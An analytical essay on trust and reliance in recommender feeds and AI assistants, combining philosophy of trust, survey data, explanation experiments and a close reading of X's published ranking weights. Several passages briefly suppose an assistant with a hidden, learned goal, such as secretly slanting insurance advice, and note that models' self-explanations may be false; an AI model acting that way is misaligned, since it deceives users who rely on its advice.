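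The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986, arguing that only trust leaves a person open to betrayal. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, and an owner whose clock fails may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. The philosopher Richard Holton describes relying on something as planning on its happening, which a person can do while having doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, which sets out both views, adds that someone who trusts a person relies on that person's competence and willingness, usually for a particular thing, so a patient may trust a surgeon to operate on her knee but not to manage her savings.

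Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust. For Baier it is goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, in her view, depending on someone to act selfishly is not trust, however confident one is that he will. Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough if a person's interest in keeping the relationship leads him to take the other's interests as part of his own. For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to rely on him to do what one believes he has committed to doing, whatever his motives.

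Hardin's theory fits a feed paid for by advertising uncomfortably well, because the company wants the woman to come back and so has an interest in not driving her away. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he treated them well. Similarly, the company will look after the interests that affect whether the woman returns, and can neglect any others if she will never notice.

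Trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of whoever receives it, and one often exists without the other. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. Her examples are investors who trusted too much, entrusting billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who trusted too little, refusing the measles vaccine and so exposing their children to a greater danger.

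### What exactly she would be trusting

In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues distinguish three levels of trust between people and machines. Inductive trust is based on the machine's past behavior. Social trust applies once the user thinks the machine has its own goals. She then has to work out how it will act, given those goals, and how to respond, as in a game against another player. Moral trust is based on a shared sense of right and wrong that can override such calculations.

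If a feed merely predicts and sorts, users need only inductive trust, the kind they place in a clock because it has kept good time. If it is directed at increasing viewing time, a user would do better to treat it like a shoe salesman on commission. He often recommends good shoes because happy customers come back, but a sensible customer is wary when he recommends the expensive pair. The user can take this approach without knowing whether the network has a learned goal. Andras and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, that people tend to overestimate the intelligence of an opaque machine and read more into their relationship with it than is there.

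People can sensibly accuse a company of breaking its word, but not a ranking formula. Facebook said in 2018 that it would show people more from friends and family, so a user who believed this had reason to feel betrayed when divisive posts gained reach. Andras and colleagues describe how people similarly trust the organisation responsible for a product rather than everyone involved in making it. Someone who buys a car doesn't need to trust each worker who made a part, because she trusts the firm, and perhaps also the rules it works under and the people who inspect it.

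So the company is usually the right one to trust, while the system is something to rely on. This works well for the written objective, which the company chooses, but less well for a learned goal, because even a well-meaning company may not know what its system has learned to pursue. A user must then trust the company's competence to identify that goal as well as its intentions, and the experiments with planted objectives suggest that this competence is limited. If she doubts either, she can still trust an outside body to catch what the company hides or misses.

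### The argument from unknown goals to lost trust

The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. To be warranted in trusting a filter, a user needs grounds for thinking that it serves her interests or a purpose she accepts.
2. A user who cannot tell whether the filter has a goal, or which, lacks such grounds.
3. So her trust in it is unwarranted.
4. People who notice that their trust is unwarranted will withdraw it.
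5. So as people come to notice, public trust in these systems will fall.

Trust can be "warranted" because it is justified, meaning it rests on good evidence, or because it is well-grounded, meaning the trusted party is trustworthy. A woman whose feed happens to serve her well may have well-grounded trust in it without justification. The argument concerns justification, so it doesn't show that the feed is untrustworthy. Its first three steps are about what people ought to think and its last two are about what they will do, and either group could be true without the other.

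### Doctors, newspapers and strangers

People trust doctors without knowing why they went into medicine, and they ask strangers for directions. Critics of Baier's view that trust relies on goodwill emphasize such cases, because trusting a stranger doesn't seem to require believing he has any. If people can trust others without knowing their motives, it is not obvious why they should have to know a feed's goal to trust it.

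Simion and Willard-Kyle go further and deny that trust always needs positive reasons. They argue that a person is entitled by default to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires it and nothing she knows counts against that trust. A patient may therefore trust a doctor to treat her properly without first investigating the doctor, because medicine has such a norm.

This answer works well for doctors but much less well for feeds, because it is hard to name the norm that requires a feed to serve the person watching it. Koene and colleagues also describe a conflict of interest that counts against trust and is central to the choice of filtering criteria, which is that the money comes from advertisers and not from users. A surgeon may also earn more by operating, and most newspapers carry advertisements. But a surgeon who operates needlessly can lose her licence, and a newspaper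 prints the same front page for everyone, so rivals and readers can notice if it favours advertisers, whereas nobody else sees the woman's feed. Koene and colleagues add that personalisation has made advertising's influence on a selection harder to notice, because the crude mismatches that used to reveal it have become rarer.

How much motives matter may also depend on the relationship. Kelsall argues in *'Trusting-to' and 'trusting-as'* (2022) that whenever we trust someone to do something, we also trust them *as* something, such as a friend or a colleague, and that this role determines whether trustworthiness requires a particular motive. A friend who visits a patient in hospital only to look kind has let her down, but a nurse with the same motive has not, provided that he does his job. On this view, someone who treats a shopping site as a shop can trust it to deliver a kettle without caring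 why it recommended that kettle, but someone who confides in an AI assistant as she would in a friend can be let down by a hidden goal.

The requirement in step 1 is therefore too strong if it means knowing motives. The user still needs grounds for thinking that the system, or whoever runs it, is bound to serve her interests or a purpose she accepts. An enforced norm can supply those grounds. Koene and colleagues reach a similar position by considering consent. Any ranking influences people, because they choose the first items on a list more often than later ones. Koene and colleagues see nothing wrong with this influence as long as the user knows the criteria and agrees to them.

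A hidden goal may matter even if it does no damage. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish a person's actual ability to govern herself from her right to be treated as someone who can. A website designed to mislead may violate that right even if it fails to fool an experienced user, whose choices remain her own. If this is right, a user could have a complaint about a deceptive feed that never changed anything she did. But the complaint requires deception, or at least a decision to treat her as a means, and a company that doesn't know what its network has learned may have done neither.

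### What a good record can justify

A user can also reply that a system has served her well for years. That is enough reason to trust an alarm clock, but when a system may have hidden goals, the strength of this argument depends on whether its record includes cases where the possible goals would have led to different behaviour. Clips A, B and C offered no such case, so no ranking of them could show whether a feed's goal was viewing time or satisfaction.

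Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her AI assistant serves her and that it secretly favours an insurer. It has given her a hundred good recipes. An assistant with either goal would have done the same, so the recipes should leave her estimate at 50%. She then asks which insurance policy to buy. Honest advice would save her £50 and slanted advice would cost her £200. Following the advice is worth on average

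0.5 × £50 − 0.5 × £200 = −£75

and she should look elsewhere. To break even, she would have to be 80% sure that the assistant serves her. For the next recipe she can go on relying on it, since neither goal gives it a reason to spoil her dinner.

Suppose she then swaps the insurers' names, and the recommendation still follows the policy terms. If an honest assistant would pass this test 95% of the time and a slanted one 20% of the time, her estimate of the chance that the assistant is honest rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. A hundred recipes couldn't have raised it that way, because they didn't test for slant. The numbers are invented, and real users have no such figures, but the advantage of a relevant test doesn't depend on them.

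A good track record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if the other party benefits from building one. O'Neill observes that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, because deceptive claims fail if people can easily detect them. For example, a salesman who plans to cheat a customer on an expensive item has a good reason to be honest about the cheap ones.

Andras and colleagues list mechanisms from game theory that can sustain cooperation between parties with different goals, including repeated dealings, reputation, and a market in which people can choose another partner. All of these work on a company that wants to keep its customers, but only if somebody notices bad treatment. The woman noticed the accident clip within seconds, but she would probably miss a slow change in which political posts she saw, so she would have no reason to complain or leave. People who do notice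 may still stay if their friends are all on the same platform.

Step 2 therefore holds only for some uses. Not knowing a system's goal is a good reason for caution over insurance, medicine and politics, where someone might gain from a different answer and the user may never find out. It gives people little reason to stop relying on the system for recipes or football clips, where the plausible goals coincide or the damage is small.

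### When others vouch for a system

Most people never test an assistant by swapping names. They use it because a friend does, or because they assume somebody has checked it. Andras and colleagues call such trust transitive and consider it a useful shortcut, but one that weakens with each intermediary and holds only in areas where the intermediary is competent. It can also collapse all at once, as when a shopper discovers that a site's review system is flawed and stops trusting every seller on it.

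Their example of how the shortcut misfires is the padlock beside a web address. It shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one, but they say that users take it as a sign that the site is secure and therefore trustworthy. A friend's recommendation has a similar limit, since she can report that her feed is entertaining but knows no more about its goal than anyone else. O'Neill argues that evidence of other people's trust is no substitute for evidence of trustworthiness, and she rejects an advertising claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

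Institutions can do better than users because they can demand information that users can't see. O'Neill says that systems of accountability, including audit, work in two ways. They give people an incentive to behave well by punishing those who don't, and they give outsiders indirect evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system may succeed at the first but fail at the second if only specialists can understand its reports. Simplifying the reports can introduce questionable assumptions. For example, school league tables that count high grades are easy to read, but they rest on the assumption that a grade in one subject is worth the same as a grade in any other.

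An auditor with access to a feed could confirm its written objective and measure many of its observed effects. A favourable report would then justify trust, as a clean set of accounts does, even for a user who understands none of it. Such an audit might take years; according to Koene and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission took two years to investigate whether Google biased its search results before clearing the company. An auditor can offer less assurance about learned goals, because failing to find one is still weak evidence that none exists. Where there is no independent check, step 3 holds for the uses that matter most, and a user's trust, as opposed to her reliance, is unjustified.

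### Whether people withdraw

In the United States, use of AI and distrust often go together, which suggests that people do not necessarily withdraw from systems whose goals they cannot establish. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from this survey that 49% use chatbots, while 59% distrust companies and 67% distrust the government over the technology. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports from the same survey that 60% say they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% say they don't, and 10% are not sure.

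These totals give only a minimum for how many people use what they distrust, since the users and the distrustful could be largely different people. Because 49% and 59% add up to 108%, at least 8% of adults must both use chatbots and distrust the companies. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% read AI summaries and distrust the companies. The real shares are probably much higher. If chatbot users distrusted the companies as often as everyone else does, about 29% of adults would both use chatbots and distrust the companies.

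The wording of such questions matters more than usual here, because some ask about reliance and others about trust.

| Survey of US adults | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2025 (5,153 people) | How often they come across AI summaries in search results | 65% at least sometimes, including 45% often or extremely often |
| Pew | Trust in the information in those summaries, among people who have seen them | About half have at least some |
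| CNN, 2026 | Trust in companies developing AI tools to do what is best for their users | 69% "a little" or "not at all" |

The first result comes from Pew Research Center, the second from Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* and the third from Good Morning America, which reported the CNN poll. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that a summary is probably accurate and that the company behind it doesn't have her interests at heart, so she may rely on the summary without trusting the company. Only the CNN question comes close to being about a goal. CNN counts people who trust companies "a little" among the doubters, whereas Pew counts people with "some" trust on the favourable side, so a lukewarm person could fall on either side depending on the poll.

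People do not clearly prefer human selection either. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2023, which covered 46 markets, 30% agreed that automatic selection based on what they had read before was a good way to get news, down from 36% in 2016. Only 27% said the same of selection by editors and journalists. Distrust of algorithms may therefore be part of a broader distrust of whoever chooses the news. This fits a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, although most knew little about the motives of either.

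O'Neill thinks polls like these are a poor guide to who or what deserves trust. They record attitudes to whole groups, and someone who distrusts bank managers in general may have good reason to trust her own. Likewise, someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI companies and then asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg has made a separate, sound judgement about a particular task.

### Discovering the filter

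Telling people something they didn't know about a system tests step 4 more directly. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues did this in a study of 40 Facebook users, published in 2015. They found that 62.5% of the users did not know that an algorithm filtered their feed. The researchers showed each person the difference between the filtered feed and everything their friends had posted. Those who hadn't known were surprised and often angry, especially when posts by close friends and relatives were missing. Because the filter was hidden, some had believed that these friends were deliberately leaving them out, and had lost some trust in them that they should have lost in Facebook.

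However, the anger faded, and by the end of the study most participants were content with what the feed selected. When the researchers contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as before they had learned of the algorithm, and knowing about it had made them more active on Facebook and given them a greater feeling of control. Forty people is a small sample, and satisfaction isn't the same as trust. The participants also learned that a filter existed and what it left out, which is less alarming than learning that it works against them. Even so, they became more active on Facebook after learning that they had been relying on something they didn't understand, which is the opposite of what step 4 predicts.

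Few users today would be surprised to hear that an algorithm selects their feed, and they have theories about how it does so. In 2016 Eslami and colleagues described ten that people held about Facebook, for instance that the feed favours friends the user interacts with, posts that are popular with everybody, or certain formats such as photographs. These are reasonable guesses about the objective written into the feed's algorithm. A user can test one, for example by ignoring a friend's posts for a week and seeing whether they disappear. But if a feed also shows posts at random and changes with everyone else's behaviour, these tests will sometimes seem to confirm a false theory. A theory can also describe the formula correctly without explaining the company's aim.

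People's theories about a system's goal tend to be suspicious, but people act on them less than one might expect. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of recommender systems on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as meals and travel. The practitioners described their efforts to make the systems trustworthy. The users considered these efforts insufficient but still used the systems. Chen and colleagues trace such tensions partly to the two sides' different objectives and unequal power. The interviews can't show how common these views are.

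People may stay because they relied on the feed without ever trusting it, because they have no better alternative, or because they decided that amusing clips are worth some manipulation. Step 4 therefore seems to be false as a general prediction, and falling use would be a poor measure of falling trust. If unknown goals do harm public trust, people will more likely keep using systems whose makers they don't believe are on their side, as the surveys find many already do.

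### More trust and better-placed trust

Companies that worry about distrust often respond with explanations. Andras and colleagues argue that explanations can create trust in a machine that nobody has used before and repair trust after a surprise. If a satellite navigation system sends a driver along an unfamiliar road, she may lose faith in it unless it shows her that an accident has blocked the usual one. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

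René Kizilcec tested the related question of how explaining an algorithm affects trust in it, in a 2016 experiment with students on an online course. Students graded each other's work, and an algorithm then corrected the grades for harsh or lenient marking. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read an explanation of the correction, and others received the explanation along with the original marks and details of how the algorithm had adjusted them. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less if they saw only the grade. The explanation restored their trust, but adding the marks and adjustment details reduced it again.

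This result supports giving people a moderate amount of information only if the aim is to raise trust, though readers often take it as general advice for designers. The students who saw the original marks may have noticed something questionable about the adjustment, in which case their lower trust was the better response. The experiment measured only how much students trusted the algorithm, so it can't establish how much trust was warranted.

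To test whether people trust an AI system only when they should, researchers need tasks with right and wrong answers. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. People working with the system did no better with explanations than when it showed only its answer and how confident it was.

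An invented example shows how such an explanation can do harm. A feed or an assistant makes 100 recommendations, 70 good for the user and 30 bad. The user gains 1 point by following a good one and loses 3 by following a bad one.

| What accompanies the recommendations | Good ones followed | Bad ones followed | Share followed | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 54% | +6 |
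| A reassuring note | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 90% | −18 |
| A note that helps her tell them apart | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 62% | +38 |

If a company judged the notes by how often people followed its recommendations, it would choose the reassuring note, even though that note leaves the user worse off than no note at all. Asking users whether they trust the system might well lead to the same choice. Using engagement as a proxy has the same problem.

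Explanations of goals are especially prone to this, because users can seldom check them. "Customers who bought this item also bought" is true and helps a shopper judge a suggestion, but Koene and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle whether the shop is manipulating her. She would see the same sentence if the shop had chosen, from everything those customers bought, the item with the highest profit margin. An assistant can give much more persuasive explanations, but the experiments on models' self-explanations found that these may be false. Andras and colleagues also discuss machines that apologise or express guilt, which can make people trust them more. They concede that for now any appearance of emotion deceives the user, and that someone will have to find a way to stop such displays from misleading people.

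A good remedy may therefore lower trust. If a feed puts viewing time ahead of what its users want, someone who learns this should trust it less, and an explanation that makes her trust it more has failed. For other systems, a good remedy should raise trust. Andras and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and that kind of distrust has its own drawbacks.

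O'Neill gives a reason to doubt that more reporting will help by itself. She says that institutions became more accountable over twenty or thirty years in order to win trust, while polls generally showed trust falling. This is only a correlation, and she accepts that malpractice was the cause in some cases. But she also blames systems of accountability that give ordinary people no evidence they can use. For example, doctors seeking consent give patients very complex paperwork, and signing it hardly helps patients judge the doctor.

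## What published code, weights and explanations tell people

A company can disclose anything from a one-paragraph description of its feed to most of what an engineer would need to rebuild it. Priyanjana Bengani, Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn divide the options into documentation for a particular user, documentation of the whole system, data, code and research. Narayanan cites their list in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on Twitter's first code release. Someone who wants to know a feed's goal should also distinguish the code from the ranking parameters (the weights and other settings in the scoring formula) and from the trained model, because these bear on different senses of "goal".

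| What the company discloses | What it can show about the goal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | The aim that the company declares | How managers trade that aim off against others |
| Ranking parameters | The written objective | What the model predicts for a given post |
| Code | Where the system applies the written objective, and the exceptions | Settings and models that the company stores elsewhere |
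| Trained model | The learned goal, if researchers test for one | Why the model learned it |
| Training data | The habits from which the model learned | What the company wanted |
| Measured effects | The observed effect | Whether anyone intended it |

Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), which announces new topic controls for Facebook, is an example of a plain description. Meta writes that its ranking systems work to bring people the content they care about, and that they infer this from likes, comments and viewing "among thousands of other signals". Meta doesn't disclose how much weight each signal gets, so the same description could also be true of a feed that put most of its weight on angry replies.

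Experts disagree about how much the data matters. Schelenz and colleagues cite the view that the data set is less relevant than the factors a system draws from it, whereas Narayanan considers data much more important than code. They probably have different readers in mind. A user may only want to know that her late-night viewing affected what she was shown, but a researcher wants to predict what the model will do with a post it has never processed, which depends on its training data.

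### X's releases from 2023 to 2026

X is the best test of what disclosure achieves, because it has published far more than its rivals. The company, then called Twitter, released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023 but left out the trained models that ranked tweets and the data behind them, so outsiders could not work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular user. The code also lacked the scoring formula. Engineers adjust the weights often and keep them in a separate file, which Twitter had to publish as well. PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, lists the main weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the author then engages with, and −369 for a report.

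Narayanan thought the formula was the most important part of the release, since no major platform had published one before. But an anonymous programmer told Fortune reporter Robison (2023) that the release was "all hat and no cattle" and that "the actual magic" was in the missing models.

People also misread what Twitter did publish. Some mistook parameters from the search software for the rules of the home timeline. Sol Messing corrected them, and NYU CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, reproduces his corrections. He added that some of the same code had once helped to rank the timeline, so the mistake was easy to make.

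In January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade site, examined the result and found a list of fifteen predicted actions but no numerical weights, trained model, training data or account of how X selects advertisements. Readers therefore learned less about the written objective than they had in 2023. X lists its next update on 15 May, about sixteen weeks later. The update added a small trained version of the ranking model, which anyone can run, and the code that places advertisements among the posts, but still no numerical weights.

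X published the weights on 13 August, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* adds that the release was ten to fifteen times larger than the previous one and included the filters. X withheld the systems that use Grok, its sister company's AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. It also does not appear to have released the user data used to train the working model.

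Social Media Today, citing Business Insider, gives the weights in round numbers. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), the marketing agency Foreground Digital's copy of the settings file, matches them to the nearest whole number.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
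| Like | 0.5 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X has kept changing the weights. Mick, who tracks the releases with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by about the start of December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had changed to −55.72. Nobody seems to have checked his figures independently, though Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*, a news article from November, gives the same intermediate value for "not interested" as he does, −53.07.

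### Two posts

With the August weights, anyone can work through a ranking by hand, provided that they invent the probabilities. Suppose the model makes these predictions about one viewer and two posts:

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Adds to A | Probability, post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
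| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.097** | | **0.143** |

Post B wins because of replies, even though the viewer is five times as likely to like A and five times as likely to report B. Before August, a reader of X's code would have known that all four actions counted but could not have told which post would win.

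JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another AI-assisted reading of the code, lists several adjustments that X makes to a score after the addition. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which would leave B ahead at 0.107. If B is the second post by the same author in the batch, it keeps 62.5% of its unadjusted score, or 0.089, and drops below A. If A is an original post by someone the viewer follows and who follows her back, the weight on replies to it rises from 5 to 20, which lifts A to 0.247.

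This last adjustment is relevant to a claim by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, that giving more weight to replies to friends' posts had sharply reduced ragebait. The published code confirms that X has such a rule, but it contains nothing about whether ragebait fell. X would have to show that with measurements.

The example also shows a limit of published weights. If the predicted chance of a report on B rises from 5 to 7 in 10,000, B's score drops to 0.096 and A ranks just above it. So the order can depend on a tiny difference in one prediction, and the predictions come from the trained model.

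### Why the weights are not exchange rates

The formula multiplies each action's weight by the predicted chance that one particular viewer will take that action. A report's weight is 468 times as large as a like's, so if the predicted chance that a viewer reports a post rises by 0.1 percentage points, the predicted chance that she likes it has to rise by 46.8 percentage points to make up for it. A claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes, but JOPR explains that this is wrong because the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received. Many reports could still affect a post through later training or through X's moderators.

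The weights also reflect how rare each action is, according to a comment in the code that both JOPR and Foreground Digital describe. Suppose a typical post has a 2% chance of a like and a 0.05% chance of having its link copied. The like then adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the score, and the copied link adds 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01. The weight for copied links is 40 times larger, but both actions add the same amount. X's engineers may have set that weight high because they value copied links, or because a small weight on such a rare action would barely affect the ranking. An outsider cannot tell which reason applies without knowing how often each action occurs.

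The weights therefore define the written objective exactly but are poor evidence of the company's aim. Someone who read the negative weights as a ranking of what X most wants to avoid would conclude that it wants to avoid a tap on "not interested" more than a block. That may be true, but we can't establish it from the weights.

Changes in the weights are just as easy to misread. On Mick's figures, the penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December. The weight on a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from 86 times that weight to 79 times. The weight on a copied link stayed at 20, so the penalty grew relative to it. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the claim that "X now punishes dull posts more" could be right or wrong depending on how people respond to the competing posts.

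The smallest number in the file, 0.004, looks negligible but may be among the most important. X adds it to a post's score for each second the model predicts the viewer will spend on the post. At 30 seconds that would add 0.12, more than post A's whole score. JOPR cautions that this is arithmetic on the coefficients, and that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

In 2023, Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently leaving such terms out, because they reward involuntary staring of the kind the accident clip provoked. By August 2026 the formula included viewing time, and in October Musk described new models that predict it more accurately and find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much these models count compared with the existing signals. The woman could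 not work out from the August weights alone how staring now affects her feed.

### What code leaves to the model and the users

Narayanan argues that the big platforms' recommenders are so alike that people who aren't engineers learn little from the code of any one of them. People who care about a recommender's effects need to know how the company has configured it, what its trained models have learned, and how the system and its users change each other over time. A company can publish the configuration without the code, and Narayanan considers publishing it an essential part of transparency. Companies generally can't publish the trained models because of privacy. Publishing files also can't replace the long research and experiments needed to understand how the system and its users affect each other.

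One of his examples is the boost that Twitter gave to paying subscribers. The 2023 code multiplied their tweets' scores by between two and four, although Twitter had advertised a boost only for replies, not for ordinary tweets. Multiplying a tweet's score does not necessarily multiply its audience by the same amount. In X's 2026 system, according to JOPR, 50 posts survive the ranking and about 35 reach the screen. Doubling a score could lift one post from 60th place to the top but another only from 900th to 400th, where still nobody would see it. And if people reply to the boosted post, their replies become data that affect later predictions. Narayanan says that only Twitter could know the boost's effect on reach, and only if it had run the experiment.

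The same applies to bias. In January 2026, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X's new code is less transparent than people might assume. Earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, he wrote, but in the new system any such preference would be inside the trained model, which has learned that posts with many reactions are likely to interest other people. He adds that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions, partly through insults and disinformation, so Musk no longer needs to ask programmers to write his worldview into the code.

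Wiedemann is right that a system can have a preference that no line of its code states. Suppose post B insults a political party. The model predicts a 5% chance of a reply because people like this viewer have replied to such insults before, and the formula multiplies that chance by 5. Neither step includes a rule about politics. His suggestion about Musk's purposes is harder to support, because he offers no measurements and one can't tell from a ranking whether its owner intended its effects.

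With a trained model, researchers could test part of this by giving it pairs of posts that differ only in which party they attack and comparing the predicted replies. X's May release makes this possible for the small model. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers also trained and ran the ranking system before the August release. But a smaller model, or one that outsiders trained on other data, may not have learned the same patterns as the model that ranks people's feeds.

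Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Several commenters raised this under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and one expected the general code to be genuine but not "the 'levers' that can be pushed on an operational system". In its January notes, X called the code "representative" of its internal model, apart from some optimisations for scale. X had also added a rule that gives posts that fish for replies no credit for predicted replies, but Mick found that the public files lacked the last switch needed to activate it. He guessed that the rule was on but could not check.

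X has also published little about its feed's effects. In October Musk shared a chart showing a rise in "user active seconds", which measures only how much people use the app. IBTimes UK describes the chart as unverified. Epstein and colleagues had to collect their own data to compare the feed with what users value.

### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Companies most often object to disclosure because they say people will game the system. Twitter gave this reason in 2023 for withholding the training code for most of its detectors of rule-breaking tweets, and X gave it again in 2026 for withholding the Grok-based systems. Narayanan argues that gaming is not, in principle, an argument against transparency, because companies can detect it and make their algorithms more resistant. He admits that this would be hard in practice at a company that had just let so many engineers go.

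The objection that disclosure helps spammers is much stronger for some secrets than for others. X has a "fast reply spam" label, which hides a suspiciously quick reply from the For You feed for 30 days. Kahawatungu reports that X does not publish the time limit. If X announced a limit of four seconds, spammers would program their software to wait five. Knowing that a copied link has a weight of 20 is much less useful to spammers, since they still have to write a post whose link the model predicts people will copy.

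People who post on X tried to use the weights. Within about a week of the August release, Social Media Today advised brands to optimise for re-sharing. By November, Kahawatungu had described a check in the code for posts that ask people to copy their links, and Mick had described labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. If these accounts are right, X responded to the gaming by building detectors and kept publishing the weights, much as Narayanan had said a company could.

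Secrecy about the detectors still has a drawback, because it hides the parts of the system that decide whether some people's posts reach anybody. Narayanan notes that platforms increasingly respond to borderline posts by quietly ranking them lower instead of deleting them, a practice that users call shadowbanning. An earlier version of X's code, for example, cut the reach of "offensive" text by 80%, according to Social Media Today, but X did not define "offensive".

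Privacy is the most serious objection, at least to publishing training data and full-size models. The data records what identifiable people watched, liked and reported, and a model trained on it may reveal some of it. Twitter suggested that outsiders train models on simulated data, which Narayanan considered valuable practice for engineers but of limited use for studying how information spreads. Weights, filters and average results identify nobody, so privacy is no reason to withhold them. Companies can let auditors or selected researchers work with sensitive material under supervision. Narayanan saw some hope in the audits that EU law requires and in voluntary collaboration with universities.

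The argument from trade secrecy has looked weaker since August 2026. X published its weights under a licence that, according to PPC Land, lets anyone use the code commercially, and it kept updating them. X evidently did not expect a rival to use them to take its business. A commenter on Slashdot gave a plausible reason: a copy of a social network's code is worth little without the network's users. But X kept its data private, and one company with an unusual owner is weak evidence of what YouTube or TikTok would lose.

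### Explanations for individual users

Schelenz and colleagues define transparency as disclosing information that the particular user can understand and that shows her why and how the system produced an outcome. A settings file on a programmers' website does not meet this definition for most people, because they cannot understand it. Even experienced readers give different accounts of X's system. X's May notes list fifteen predicted actions, JOPR counts about sixty in the August code, and Kahawatungu refers to thirty scoring metrics in November. Some of these differences may reflect changes X made between releases, but an ordinary user could not tell.

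Platforms have tried to explain their selections with short notices. In 2019, Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this post?", which a user can open from a menu on the post. It lists factors such as how often she interacts with the author and with posts of that kind.

In August 2026, X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, wrote that X wanted the public to be able to answer three questions for themselves: "Am I shadowbanned?", "Is X fair?" and "Why am I seeing this post?" Along with the code, X released a page called "Under the Hood", which shows people whether X has put labels on their account or posts that could limit their reach. In the pilot, X offers the page to randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month. The labels come as a JSON file, a format meant for software, and ETV Bharat suggests that non-technical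 users may need an AI tool to interpret it.

The page is a sensible compromise on gaming, because a person learns that a detector has flagged her but not how it works. It partly answers Coleman's first question, though the answer is seldom a plain yes or no. JOPR describes two sets of visibility rules, with 26 fewer checks for posts by authors the viewer follows. A post may therefore reach its author's followers but not appear in strangers' feeds.

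The page doesn't explain to viewers why they are seeing a post. It is for people who post, and those who only read or watch aren't eligible. To explain why a viewer was shown post B, X would have to show her its predictions about her, for instance that she had a 5% chance of replying, and that replies supplied most of the score. The public code contains the formula but not these predictions. X could show them to her without exposing other people's records, since they are about her own behaviour.

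European Union law requires a more general explanation. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. They must include the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

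Article 27 does not require numbers, and a description without numbers can fit opposite rankings. If X cut the weight on replies from 5 to 1, A would score 0.057 and B −0.057, so A would rank above B. With either weight, X could truthfully write that it considers likes, replies, shared links and reports. Adding that replies count for more than likes would not distinguish the two versions, because it is true of both.

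The duty to give reasons could require a company to explain its aim. In X's code, a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, and a proper explanation would have to separate how much of that difference is due to the rarity of copied links from how much is due to the company's preference for them. People could then hold the company to its stated aim. A platform might instead write that it gives more weight to signals of relevance, which explains almost nothing. Terms and conditions are also written for all users, so they can't explain why the woman was shown the accident clip.

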